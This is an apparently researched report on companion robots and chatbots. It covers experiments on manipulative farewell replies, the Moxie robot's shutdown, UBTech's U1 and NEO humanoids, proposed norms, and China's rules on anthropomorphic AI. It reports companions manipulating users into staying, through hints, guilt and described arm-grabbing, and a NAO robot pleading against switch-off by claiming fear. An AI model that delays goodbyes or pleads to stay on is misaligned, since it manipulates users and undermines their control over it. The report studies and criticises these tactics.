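De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The companion gave one of six randomly assigned replies, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

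| Companion's reply to the farewell | Extra time | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint that it had not had an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user was leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea that it existed only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

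All five manipulative replies kept people longer, apparently for reasons other than affection. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Neither guilt nor enjoyment had a measurable role. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three quarters of the users had repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, and one reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". In another experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

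The closest text equivalent to NAO's plea is the last reply in the table, which added 26 seconds to the conversation. We can't tell from these numbers whether the robot was more persuasive, because leaving a robot on takes no effort while staying in a chat takes time, and NAO also claimed to be afraid of what would happen to it. A fair test would have a chatbot and a robot make the same plea against the same kind of shutdown.

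The most effective tactic may not drive customers away. Another 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply and 70 after the needy plea, but only 43 after the hint. A robot maker that earns money from continued use would have the same incentive to delay goodbyes and more ways to do so, since a humanoid could physically grab someone's arm, which the app could only describe.

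### The end of Moxie

The families who owned Moxie faced a permanent goodbye that the company had chosen for them, whereas a user who says goodbye to an app can come back the next day.

Moxie, a small blue robot for children aged 5 to 10, combined several features that researchers have mostly tested separately. According to CCCB Lab's *Technogrief*, it kept eye contact, had seven points of articulation and was covered in a soft material for hugging. Its maker, Embodied, designed it as a "living character" instead of a toy. In Embodied's *Moxie Presents Social-Emotional Learning (SEL) for Life*, the robot is on a mission from a fictional Global Robotics Laboratory to learn how to be a good friend, and the child is its mentor. Moxie cost $799, and Embodied made it specifically with autistic children in mind, according to Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust*.

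In December 2024 Embodied told customers that it was closing, as Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported. Embodied's *Closing FAQs* said that a lead investor had pulled out of a funding round at the last minute. Moxie's conversations depended on remote servers, and without them the robot would no longer interact at all. The company expected this to happen "within days" but could not give a date. It offered no general refunds, and parents who were still paying in instalments had to contact their lender. It said its terms of service let it end the service at any time without notice.

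Embodied gave parents a letter from the fictional laboratory to help them explain the shutdown. The letter used a story the child already knew, so parents didn't have to explain the company's finances to a young child. They still had to break the news and deal with what followed. A child whose job had been to teach Moxie might also wonder whether they had done it badly.

Some children were very upset. Longreads (2026), quoting a feature by Sara Harrison in MIT Technology Review, describes a TikTok video in which a child wails, "I don't want her to leave." One parent wrote, "My autistic child is devastated," and another hoped to have a couple of days to say goodbye. CCCB Lab describes a video in which a parent breaks the news to a girl and tells her to play with Moxie as much as she can for now.

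These reactions are better evidence of a bond than a high score after one laboratory session, because the children had lived with the robot and were distressed at losing it. But the reactions don't show how common such distress was, because parents are more likely to film a sobbing child than one who goes back to playing, and people are more likely to share that video. Some of the distress may have come from how the children heard the news, or from seeing their parents upset.

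Adults also tried to keep the robot running. Popular Science's *'I love you… goodbye'* reports that some parents proposed subscription fees "far above" anything Embodied had considered, others suggested making the technology public, and some allegedly offered to buy the company. Offering to pay more is stronger evidence that someone values the robot than posting a sad comment online, but a parent might do so to protect a $799 purchase or a child's therapy, as well as a friendship.

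### What happened to the robots afterwards

Moxie lasted longer than the first announcement implied. According to the FAQ, the cloud services could not be "replicated locally", but former members of the technical team then began to build a replacement. Techdirt's *Embodied Is Actually Trying To Release 'Moxie' Robots* describes the plan for OpenMoxie, a program that would let owners run the robot from their own computers.

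Embodied released OpenMoxie before shutting its servers down. Its *OpenMoxie Release* told owners to install a final update on the robot, then set up OpenMoxie themselves. There was no customer support, so the company directed people to Reddit and a TikTok video. The servers went off on 30 January 2025, according to Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die*. Robots with the update could still offer features such as daily missions and reading activities, but those without it could not use OpenMoxie.

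Children whose parents had prepared them to lose Moxie within days had about seven more weeks with it, and some then got it back in a different form. That is kinder than a sudden end, but it also makes the loss hard to understand. Psychologists call a loss without a clear ending an "ambiguous loss", as when a relative with dementia is physically present but no longer seems to be the same person. Pataranutaporn (2026), at the MIT Media Lab, applies this idea to AI companions and proposes building a life cycle into them from the start, so that users know the relationship will end.

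Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026), in *Rip Moxie*, also recommend preparing users for a robot's last interactions as carefully as companies prepare them for the first. After analysing messages from Moxie's maker and users' online reactions, they conclude that the lack of a planned farewell left parents with the emotional and technical work. A company usually needs such a plan when it has run out of money, so it would have to prepare the farewell and any offline version while business was still good.

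Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, asked 72 people in the United States who should be responsible when a shutdown like Moxie's distresses a child. The participants thought the company, parents and developers shared the responsibility. The study shows what adults consider fair, but it didn't measure how much the children suffered or for how long.

Moxie's is not the only such case. Six Degrees of Robotics reports the later collapse of Aldebaran, which made NAO and Pepper, the robots used in many of the experiments on trust and obedience. Jibo, an earlier home robot, was about a foot tall and had a round screen for a face. AP describes Christal White, a Texan whose Jibo played word games with her children but interrupted her conference calls. After more than two years it had begun to annoy her, and she and her husband had already discussed moving it. AP still uses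 her as an example of people who feel sad when a robot "dies". Her mixed feelings resemble those of participants in the month-long trial of warm and cold personalities, who came to want a chatbot more while liking it less.

### When the robot stays, and when it comes back

Zhao and McEwen (2025), in *The robot that stayed*, interviewed 19 families who had hosted a reading robot in 2021, when their children were between three and six. Four years later, the children had outgrown its lessons, but 18 of the families still had the robot.

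Many families kept charging the robot or turning it on, and some used it to play music. Others treated it as a souvenir of early childhood or passed it on with a small ceremony resembling a retirement. Zhao and McEwen compare this with the funerals that Japanese owners held for Aibo robot dogs after Sony ended support.

These families did not experience a shutdown, so the study provides little evidence about distress. Keeping a robot is also weak evidence of attachment. Parents keep a child's first shoes without needing them for comfort, and as the researchers note, people may keep an expensive device because throwing it away seems wasteful or because it might be useful again. Still, the study shows that a robot can remain part of a family after it stops serving its original purpose, and the change can be gradual. Moxie's owners didn't have that option because the company decided when the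 relationship would end.

Researchers can also study loss by taking a robot away temporarily. *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* followed five women aged 85 to 90 who lived at home with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. They had RoBoHoN, a talking robot made by Sharp, for two to five months, went without it for two months, and then had it again for 18 months. All five used it in daily life, and four wanted to keep using it after the study. The women said they enjoyed talking to it, but psychological tests showed no consistent improvement.

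Novelty can't explain wanting to keep a robot after such a long time. But wanting to keep a robot isn't the same as being distressed at losing it, and five people are too few to show what most older owners would feel. A larger study could use the same gap to ask people each week whether they missed the robot and whether they sought company elsewhere.

### When a text companion changes or disappears

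People grieve for companions that never had a body. In 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay from its companion app, and users reported reactions resembling grief, according to De Freitas and colleagues. The app remained available and the companions kept their names and avatars, but they behaved differently, and that was enough to make some users feel they had lost someone.

When Moxie shut down, children likewise lost the character that had talked to them, though they kept the robot's body. In both cases the personality depended on software that the company controlled, so owning the robot gave families little more security than having the app on a phone. Ambiguous loss can also occur with a companion that has no body, since one that answers to the same name but behaves differently may be as confusing as a silent robot.

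OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days after complaints, and retired it again in February 2026. Some users said they had lost a friend or partner, while others missed a writing style or a tool that suited their work. The protests therefore show that people valued the model, but not how many were attached to it. They also show that people can react strongly to losing a product that wasn't sold as a companion.

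A much larger shutdown may be coming. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to *Character.AI Files for Bankruptcy Weeks After Disney Hired Its Former CEO* (Gil, 2026). The company kept its service running while it looked for a buyer, and expected to complete a sale by late November or early December. It warned that it might close the service if no buyer wanted to operate it. Text companions can fail for the same financial reasons as robots, even though they cost nothing to manufacture.

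### What a body adds to the loss

When a robot is discontinued, its body remains. Someone who loses a chatbot may still have old conversations, but not an object they see every day. On an owners' forum, in a thread called *Setting Up OpenMoxie for Your Moxie Robot*, one person described their inactive Moxie as being in "suspended animation" and planned to charge it for about an hour a day until they could afford a computer to revive it. The body might prolong grief by sustaining hope, or it might make the loss easier by giving the family something to keep or bury. The reading robot and the Aibo funerals suggest that some people use the body in this second way.

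Other members of the household are also more likely to share the loss of a robot than the loss of a chatbot. A chatbot user can have an intense relationship that nobody else knows about and grieve alone when it ends. Moxie's shutdown involved parents as well as children, and a robot in the living room might matter to siblings or visiting grandparents too. Sharing the loss could bring comfort, but parents also have to manage other people's feelings while they try to install server software. For someone who lives alone with a robot, the loss may be no more shared than it is with an app.

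The price gives owners another reason to resist a shutdown. A family that spent $799 on a robot, and may still owe instalments, loses money as well as a companion. It may also keep using the robot longer than it otherwise would, to justify the cost. Continued use of a robot is therefore harder to interpret than continued use of a free app, because it could reflect attachment, reluctance to waste money, or both.

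None of this shows that losing a robot hurts more than losing a chatbot. The most visible Moxie owners were young children, while the Replika and GPT-4o users who protested were largely adults, and no study has measured both kinds of loss on the same scale. The month-long trial of chatbot personalities included questions on separation distress, which researchers could also ask families when a robot's service ends. They would need to start before the company announces the closure to record how attached people were while they still expected the robot to stay.

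## The first lifelike humanoids sold as companions, and the behavioural norms proposed for them

Unlike Moxie, the U1 is built to look like a person. It has silicone skin and a human face, and its full-body versions are as tall as an adult. The Shenzhen robot maker UBTech launched it on 30 June 2026 and calls it the first full-size lifelike humanoid designed for mass production. The American company Realbotix already sold lifelike humanoids, but Koetsier (2026), in *Robots*, puts the price of its earlier models at around $200,000. The cheapest U1 costs less than a tenth of that.

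### What UBTech is selling

The prices in the table come from China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026), and the specifications come from two Chinese trade reports, 文's *优必选推出三款超仿生人形机器人* (2026) and 中财网's *优必选首获消费级大单 渠道跑通但交付成关键胜负手* (2026).

| Model | Price in yuan | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| U1 Lite | 119,800 (about $17,600) | Half a body, weighing under 14 kg, with facial expressions |
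| U1 Pro | 169,800 | A full body that stands in one place and does no chores |
| U1 Ultra | 880,000 (female) or 990,000 (male) | A full body that walks and dances, mainly for businesses |

UBTech advertises 88 "degrees of freedom", or independent movements, for the series. The Lite, the model that most households could afford, has only 24 powered ones.

The U1 combines most of the features that researchers have tested separately. Its electronic skin detects where and how hard someone touches it, so it can respond to a hug, according to humanoid.guide's *UBTech unveils UWorld U1 humanoid robots for home use*. UBTech also says that people can feel the robot's warmth in a hug while it senses their heartbeat, according to a Hangzhou newspaper report by 顾 (2026), *1.3万人抢着下单的优必选机器人 原来只卖“情绪价值”，连“仿生”都差点意思*. 顾 watched the launch online and found the speech fluent but the faces stiff, the kind of mismatch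 that may make a lifelike figure eerie.

In its launch announcement, UBTech (2026) says the robot's language model recognises more than 20 emotional states with over 90% accuracy, but it doesn't describe the test. Even a genuine 90% would leave many false alarms about rare states. Suppose an owner is in serious distress in 2% of conversations, and the robot judges correctly 90% of the time whether or not the distress is there. The share of its alarms that are genuine would be

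(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

or about one in six. This matters because UBTech lists psychological support among the robot's uses.

The privacy claims also need a closer look. Chang (2026), in *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China*, reports that the emotional model runs on a Rockchip RK3588 processor inside the robot, and that user data stays on the device. But UBTech also advertises reasoning by models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Storing just 100 billion parameters at four bits each takes

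100 × 10⁹ × 4 / 8 = 50 × 10⁹ bytes, or 50 GB

and that processor supports at most 32 GB of memory. The larger models therefore probably run on remote servers, at least for the cheaper robots, and UBTech itself promises "minimal cloud dependency" rather than none. If so, its customers could lose part of their companion's personality in the way Moxie's did.

### Where the robots have gone

By launch day UBTech had taken 13,361 orders, more than 12 times the number of full-size humanoids it sold in 2025. An order required a deposit of only 3,000 yuan, less than 2% of the price of a Pro and refundable until 15 July. 钛媒体's *交付缩水八成，优必选给具身智能泼了一盆冷水*, a September column on a Chinese technology site, points out that UBTech has not published how many customers paid the balance.

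Deliveries began on 16 September. The first recipients were two car-dealership groups and a robot park in Korea, where the robots greet visitors and attract crowds. Twelve days later, customer service at UBTech's online shop told a reporter that the robots were still on pre-sale and none had shipped, while the company insisted that deliveries had started, according to 杨 (2026), in *独家|仿生机器人交付延期？* Both statements could be roughly true if businesses received their robots first.

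UBTech had hoped to fill every order in 2026, but in late August its finance chief lowered the forecast to between 1,500 and 2,000 robots, at most 15% of the orders. On 11 November the dealership group Yongda agreed to buy 400 Pros for delivery by the end of the year, which would take up 20% to 27% of the year's forecast supply. 金融界's *优必选与永达汽车签约 400台U1 Pro订单金额超6500万元* (2026) lists their intended uses as product trials, sales promotion and customer service.

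Customers meet a car showroom's robot for only a few minutes, so it is unlikely to become anyone's companion, but it could still influence them. Some of the people who haggled with Pepper thought it more reliable than a text agent, and a dealership could profit if customers thought the same of its robot.

Little is known about why households buy the robot, let alone how they live with it. A Beijing investor named Song paid 159,800 yuan for a female Pro, knowing that it would not cook or scrub floors. humanoid.guide's *UBTech lines up September deliveries for U1 home humanoids* quotes Song as saying that "the happiest part is often the waiting", and reports that Song bought the robot to take part in something new. 谢 (2026), in *你会买个“赛博伴侣”回家吗*, describes a 40-year-old in Hangzhou who lives alone and plays romance games, and who paid the deposit to find out what a robot's company feels like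 but hesitated on seeing the full price. Both sound more curious than lonely, but two people are too few to generalise from.

Return rates won't reveal much about attachment either. The online shop told 顾 that customers can't return a U1 without a specific reason once it has shipped, so disappointed buyers may end up keeping theirs. The robot's phone app would be more useful for research. Buyers can already use it to talk to the character while they wait for the body, so researchers could measure their attachment before and after delivery. The buyers would be self-selected, but each would serve as their own comparison.

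### "Always loyal", but not a partner

AFP's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026) quotes the promise that the robot "will never betray you" and will love its owner unconditionally. Six days after the launch, UBTech answered public criticism by saying its lifelike robots offer emotional companionship, which the state encourages, and are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners".

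The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since a loyal companion need not be a partner, but the marketing points towards romance. 艾 (2026), in the Economic Observer essay *优必选*, reports that the theme of the launch was "Love is eternal" and cites the company's instructions to give the female model an attractive waist-to-hip ratio and the male one visible abdominal muscles. UBTech sells the robot only to adults. It has also said it may well enter the market for romance games aimed at women, according to 财新网's *优必选发布仿生陪伴机器人 称很可能进入乙游赛道* (2026).

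The denial concerns only what the product is called, so a buyer still doesn't know whether a U1 will say "I love you" or how it will respond if its owner proposes marriage. UBTech also can't guarantee lifelong loyalty, because a software update, a new owner of the company or a bankruptcy could change the robot's character overnight. AFP's *Chinese Company Rolls Out Hyper-Realistic Humanoid Robots for Companionship* (2026) notes that the robot has cameras in its eyes, sensors in its chest, and microphones, so whether it "betrays" anyone depends partly on who can access the recordings.

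UBTech's founder, Zhou Jian, has said that the robot will never call its owner annoying. Critics object to this compliance. 艾 worries that people who get used to complete control over something that looks human will find equality harder in real relationships. Bai Huiren, a philosopher at Zhejiang University whom 顾 interviewed, fears that people will come to see compliance as the ideal and lose practice at handling disagreement. Both predictions are plausible, but neither critic offers evidence, and a compliant text companion should raise the same concern.

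UBTech also plans to donate 100 robots in 2026, customised with facial reconstruction and voice copying to "recreate designated individuals". The recipients would include older people living alone and children growing up apart from their parents, although the company restricts sales to adults. According to humanoid.guide's *UBTECH unveils UWORLD U1 humanoids with claimed 13,361 orders*, the announcement contains no procedure for getting consent from the people copied and no clinical validation of the support the robots are meant to provide. A child could grow attached to a copy of an absent mother, then lose it when the service ends.

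### NEO, a humanoid sold for housework

1X, a robotics company founded in Norway, sells its humanoid NEO mainly as household help. It opened orders in October 2025 at $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent, and planned the first deliveries to American homes for 2026. NEO has a soft knitted suit and two dark camera eyes instead of a lifelike face. Its built-in language model lets it answer questions and draw on earlier conversations.

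Some of NEO's work depends on teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. An owner can schedule a 1X employee to look through NEO's cameras and guide it through a chore it hasn't learned. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO before orders opened, a person controlled everything she saw it do.

Owners could become attached to NEO even if none of them buy it for company, since people have bonded with bomb-disposal robots and vacuum cleaners. NEO stays in the home and, unlike a vacuum cleaner, talks and remembers. But people may never grow very fond of a clumsy machine that drops plates.

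Teleoperation makes such a bond hard to interpret. An owner might thank NEO for careful work that a stranger did, or say something private without realising an employee could hear. Knowing about the operator could also break the illusion that the robot has a character of its own. The effect on deference is just as uncertain, because people in the quiz experiments followed AI advisers more often than human ones.

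文 reports that UBTech itself expects capable all-round household robots to take another five to ten years. For now, a lifelike face and the ability to do chores come in separate products. Comparing the owners of each after a year would be informative, but the two products attract different customers, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of the face.

General-purpose language models can now control a humanoid's movements in simulation, and Realbotix lets customers connect its robots to ChatGPT or Claude for conversation. Andrew Kiguel of Realbotix compares the company's AI to a SIM card that moves between devices, so that a user can reach the same friend on a laptop, a phone or a robot. A chatbot that flatters people or tries to delay goodbyes may do the same when it runs on a robot.

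### The Chinese industry initiative

Four days after the U1 launch, Chinese industry bodies published an initiative on companion humanoids. Reports differ on who issued it. The state broadcaster CCTV named the China Humanoid Robotics Committee of 100 and the China Machinery Industry Federation, according to 第一财经's *规范引导情感陪伴人形机器人健康发展 两协会联合倡议* (2026). Gasgoo's *Saying Goodbye to "Unregulated Growth," Robot Branch Issues Proposal* credits only the federation's Robot Branch and gives the document a different title. The Committee of 100 is an industry and research group founded in 2023 under the guidance of the industry ministry, according to IT之家's *规范引导情感陪伴人形机器人健康发展，两协会联合倡议* (2026).

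There may have been two overlapping documents. Gasgoo describes a short appeal for ethics and unity, while CCTV describes a longer list that also covers product quality and research. UBTech's endorsement of the initiative that night used phrases that match both. CCTV's attribution of the text on companion robots has the best support, because a Beijing humanoid-robot centre that endorsed the text the same day also named the committee and the federation (王, 2026, *北京人形机器人创新中心发布关于规范和引导情感陪伴人形机器人发展的倡议响应*).

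By CCTV's account, the initiative asks companies to build safety and ethics into design, research, advertising and use, and to protect personal information, manage quality and prevent physical injury. The rest is industrial policy, such as investing in core technology and sharing platforms. CCTV's summary does not mention emotional dependence, touch, children, the end of a service or any threshold for companies to meet, so UBTech could accept the whole initiative within hours without changing the robot.

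RFID世界网's *优必选回应仿生机器人伦理与续航问题* (2026) describes a stricter version of the initiative, one that rejects suggestive marketing and any claim that robots can replace human company. Neither clause appears in the CCTV or Gasgoo accounts, and the article is a repost credited only to "the internet", so both may be the writer's interpretation. If genuine, they would be the most useful part of the document. China's binding rules on humanlike AI services, which took effect on 15 July, deal with dependence much more directly than the initiative does.

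UBTech has also set up an ethics committee, which it announced at the launch, four weeks after it began taking orders. It had started advertising for outside advisers only the week before the launch. The company says it has been building its ethics procedures since 2023, so some review may have happened earlier. Yan Jianguo, the lawyer who leads the committee's legal advisers, said that fitting humanoids into a legal framework was new to the advisers too (罗, 2026, *热点回应丨“赛博伴侣”走进现实了？*).

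### What existing standards and model specifications cover

BS 8611, a voluntary British standard on the ethical design of robots, was first published in 2016. It treats deception, addiction to robots and anthropomorphism as hazards that designers should assess alongside physical ones. It also advises against unnecessary anthropomorphism, but the maker of a lifelike companion can argue that a human appearance is necessary because customers are paying for it.

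IEEE 7014, published in 2024 by the engineering association IEEE, covers systems with "emulated empathy", which detect, respond to or simulate emotions. It applies whether or not the system has a body, so it covers both the U1 and a sympathetic chatbot. Like BS 8611, it is mostly about how a company should identify and manage ethical risks, and neither standard gives a simple yes or no on whether a robot may ask for a hug.

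An older, more direct proposal came from Britain in 2010, when researchers convened by two research councils wrote five principles of robotics. One says that designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and should make it clear that a robot is a machine. A U1 meets the second half in that its buyers know they have bought a machine. But someone with dementia might not know this, or might forget it, and UBTech advertises elder care as one of the robot's uses.

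AI developers also publish specifications for how their models should behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, since revised, told the assistant to support people's ties with others. It gave guidance for voice as well as text but had no section on robots. In 2024, Google DeepMind wrote a "robot constitution" for a system that let language models choose tasks for real robots. Its rules, such as avoiding tasks that involve people or sharp objects, were meant to prevent injuries and did not cover relationships.

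### Norms for a robot in the home

The experiments provide some basis for more specific rules that could fill this gap. One rule would require a robot to get consent before touching anyone. NAO's pats seemed to make students more agreeable without making them fonder of it, so touch may influence people who don't notice its effect. Because announcing each contact sometimes made touch less pleasant, an owner could give standing permission and withdraw it at any time. The robot would need to ask visitors separately. The rule should also forbid touch while the robot is selling something or asking for a favour. If a hug lets the robot read someone's heartbeat, it should need separate consent for the measurement.

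Another proposed norm is that a robot should not plead against being switched off. NAO's plea that it was afraid of the dark persuaded some people to leave it running. A robot should still give facts that help its owner decide, such as that an update is half finished or that switching it off will cancel a medication reminder. Low batteries are a harder case, since a U1 runs for only two to four hours and will often need charging. It can report that its battery is at 10%, but if it says it feels weak and needs its owner, it is soliciting care.

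Claims of love or loyalty are harder to regulate, because some adults want to hear them. The warm chatbot in Kirk and colleagues' trial increased separation distress, but its warmth combined several traits, so the trial did not isolate the effect of saying "I love you". A reasonable rule would allow a robot to express love in a story or role-play that the user has started, but forbid it from presenting that love as a fact about itself. The same rule should apply to advertisements, because a company that promises unconditional love at launch gains little credibility by programming the robot to deny it later.

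A robot that gives instructions should also make its uncertainty visible, though this alone may not be enough. In the medication study, making the robot more transparent did not measurably change how many people followed it. For anything with serious consequences, the robot should therefore send people to an independent check, such as the label on the bottle. Its movements should also match its words, because people may follow its arm if it points firmly at a door while saying it isn't sure where the exit is.

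Children need stricter limits. They conformed to a group of robots that adults resisted, and many of Moxie's owners were too young to understand why it would stop working. A robot could refuse to keep secrets from a child's parents and never start physical contact with a child. Before selling any robots, its maker could also prepare a farewell for them to give if they are discontinued. These limits have to apply whenever a child is present, because a robot sold only to adults can still meet the buyer's children or a neighbour's.

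NEO is a reason to propose one more rule: a robot should show clearly when a human operator is controlling it, who employs the operator, and what the operator can see and hear.

### Are the rules for chatbots enough?

Most of these norms already make sense for a chatbot.

| Norm | Applies to a text chatbot? | What a body changes |
|---|---|---|
| Consent before touch | No | Adds contact, and readings taken through it |
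| No pleading against switch-off | Yes, for goodbyes | The robot could hold someone's arm or stand in front of the switch |
| No sincere claims of love or loyalty | Yes | A gaze or a hug can suggest love without words |
| Visible uncertainty | Yes | Pointing can look more certain than the words |
| Extra limits with children | Yes | Children meet a robot without opening an account |
| Disclosure of a human operator | Yes | The operator can see and move around the home |

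The overlap is one argument for a single set of norms. Realbotix wants customers to keep the same AI friend on every device, and it would be strange to let that friend declare its love on a phone but not through a robot. Separate rules might also encourage companies to move their most manipulative behaviour to the device with the weaker rules. The experiments have not shown that a body makes people more dependent than text does, so a stricter limit on emotional language for robots would be based on intuition, while millions of people already use companion apps that discourage them from leaving.

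Supporters of separate norms can reply that regulators should not wait for a year-long trial before dealing with a product that watches, listens and hugs. 艾 argues that a lifelike robot is both a tool and the object of a relationship, and that society has no settled rules for treating something like that. The uncertainty applies more to attachment than to the other differences between robots and chatbots. It is clear without a controlled trial that a robot, unlike a text chatbot, could block a doorway or touch a guest who never agreed to its terms of service.

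One set of conversational norms for every device, with a short supplement for robots, would probably work better. The supplement would cover touch, physical obstruction, bystanders and remote operators. It would apply to both NEO and the U1, since a robot sold to do laundry can also frighten a visitor or befriend a child. If long-term studies find that people become dependent on a robot faster than on the same character in an app, regulators would have grounds to tighten the emotional rules for robots as well.

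## What existing rules require of a companion robot: China, California and the European Union

Unlike the industry initiative, China's binding rules on companion AI contain thresholds and penalties. Five government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, after a public consultation that ran from 27 December to 25 January, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Measures have been in force since 15 July.

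None of their 32 articles mentions robots, but they cover much of what a companion humanoid does. Several are written as if the user were alone and using a screen.

### Which robots China's Measures cover

The Measures apply to services that offer the public continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication. City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text (2026) lists the forms such a service can take as text, images, audio, video "and so on". The Measures clearly cover a U1 that comforts its owner by voice, and its hugs could come under "and so on". They exclude customer service without continuing emotional interaction, so they would cover the robot as a companion at home but probably not as a sales assistant in a car showroom.

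NEO is a harder case, because people buy it for housework but it also talks and remembers. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a test proposed by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar on the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. An exchange would count as emotional if the system did at least two of three things: recognise emotions, let those emotions affect its replies, and reply in a structured, empathetic style. The test is only a proposal, but it would regulate machines by what they do rather than by what their makers call them. UBTech's advertising suggests that the U1 does all three things. NEO might do none of them while folding laundry, but two when its owner comes home in tears.

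Two changes from the draft leave gaps. The draft covered "products or services", as 贾 and 龙 (2026) noted, while the final text covers only services. A company that sold a robot with all its software on board and no online account could argue that it was selling a product. UBTech would find that argument difficult if the U1 relies partly on remote servers, as seems likely. The final text also dropped the definition of "provider". 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, object that the final text doesn't separate companies that deal with users from those that supply the underlying model. If a robot maker licenses its language model from another company, it is unclear how the two should divide the duties.

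The Measures do not treat a robot more strictly than an app. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, argues that a body doesn't necessarily increase emotional risk, because text leaves more to the imagination. The lawyers think a body mainly adds the risks of physical injury and of recording inside the home. They make an exception for very lifelike robots modelled on a particular person, where several risks combine. They cite no experiments, but the evidence that a body increases attachment is weak, which fits their view.

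### Dependence, children and copied relatives

Article 8 deals with dependence, but English versions of it differ. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists excessive catering to users, inducing dependence "or" undermining their real relationships. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) joins the three with "and", and the Japanese translation also appears to link them. If all three are required, a regulator would have to show that a robot had damaged its owner's relationships, which would be hard if the owner had few to begin with.

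Article 10 may be easier to enforce. It forbids providers from making it a goal of their service to replace human contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. A regulator could look for evidence of such a goal in design documents or advertisements. UBTech would have difficulty explaining its promise of unconditional love, although the promise wouldn't prove that the company had such a goal.

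The Measures address deference through a separate ban on manipulating users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. A mistake, such as announcing the wrong time for a pill, would not breach the ban. A robot that patted its owner's hand while recommending a paid upgrade might breach it, although the Measures don't mention touch. The regulator would have to show that the pat was manipulative, and the small experiment in which NAO patted students' hands would be weak evidence of that.

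Article 14 is much clearer. It bars providers from offering minors a virtual partner or relative, and requires a parent's consent for other emotional services to children under 14. This could stop part of UBTech's plan to donate robots that recreate particular people, since the intended recipients include children growing up apart from their parents. A robot that recreates a child's mother is very close to what the article bans, though a company could try to persuade a regulator that a physical robot isn't "virtual".

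Older people have less protection. The draft prohibited services that simulate an older user's relatives (Mayer Brown, 2026), but the final text does not. China has also drafted rules on digital humans that would require consent before anyone models a person's face. 黄 (2026), in *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, reports that these draft rules define a digital human as existing in a non-physical world, which leaves out a silicone copy. The person copied could still rely on China's Civil Code, which protects likeness and voice.

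Providers must also identify minors and switch them to a mode with options such as time limits and parental controls. An app usually has one account holder, who is probably the person typing. A robot in a living room may speak to a father, his eight-year-old and a neighbour within a minute, though only the father has registered. To identify the child, the robot would have to analyse the face or voice of everyone present, including the adults.

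董 and 汪 also criticise the Measures for defining vulnerable groups by age alone, which leaves adults with an intellectual disability or a serious mental illness without special protection until old age. They propose giving users a risk questionnaire before they start an immersive service and adjusting its features to the results. For a robot, that check would have to come before the sale, because a buyer who failed it afterwards would already have paid 169,800 yuan.

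### Reminders and exits

Article 18 requires providers to make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI. In the Legal Affairs Reference interview *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), the governance researcher Xin Yanyan describes this as a duty to all users. The draft specified reminders at first use and at each new login, but the final text leaves the timing open. If a provider notices signs of excessive dependence, it must conspicuously remind the user again that the content comes from an AI.

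The rules also require a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. In Latham & Watkins' summary, this applies to users who show signs of dependence. The full text puts the reminder in a separate sentence without that condition, so it applies to every user.

A robot could give both reminders aloud, without a screen. The article gives pop-ups as an example, but the time reminder can also come through the conversation, and the AI reminder through any conspicuous method.

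"Continuous use" is harder to apply. Someone who talks to a robot for 90 minutes each at breakfast, after work and before bed will use it for four and a half hours a day without triggering a reminder. If the clock runs whenever the robot is on, it will interrupt people who haven't used it all afternoon. A U1's battery would run out after one or two reminders anyway.

Article 19 requires providers to give users an easy way to end a conversation. When a user asks to leave by voice, keyword or on-screen control, the service must stop promptly, and the provider may not prolong the conversation to keep the user from leaving. This would prohibit most of the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps, and probably NAO's plea to stay switched on.

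For a robot, however, stopping could mean ending the conversation, turning off the cameras or cutting power to the motors. The Measures don't distinguish between these three actions. A walking humanoid that cuts its power immediately may fall on someone, and one that stops talking may still be filming. A sensible standard would require the robot to stop talking at once, move to a safe position and show whether it is still recording.

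Article 20 requires providers to tell users in advance when ending a service or, if they can't, to publish a notice promptly. It sets no minimum notice period and requires no refund or offline version, so the few days' warning that Moxie's owners first received would probably have complied.

### Assessments and fines

A provider must send a safety assessment to the provincial regulator when it launches a service or adds an emotional function, when new technology substantially changes the service, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. UBTech's 13,361 orders are far below those user thresholds. It launched the U1 two weeks before the Measures took effect but delivered the first robots two months afterwards, so it is arguable whether the launch required an assessment, though regulators can order one either way.

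The assessment covers training data, emergencies, complaints, the protection of children and older people, and users' ages and hours of use. It does not specifically cover touch or the recording of visitors, or explicitly require providers to measure users' attachment. Hours of use are a poor substitute for measuring attachment when a robot is always in the room.

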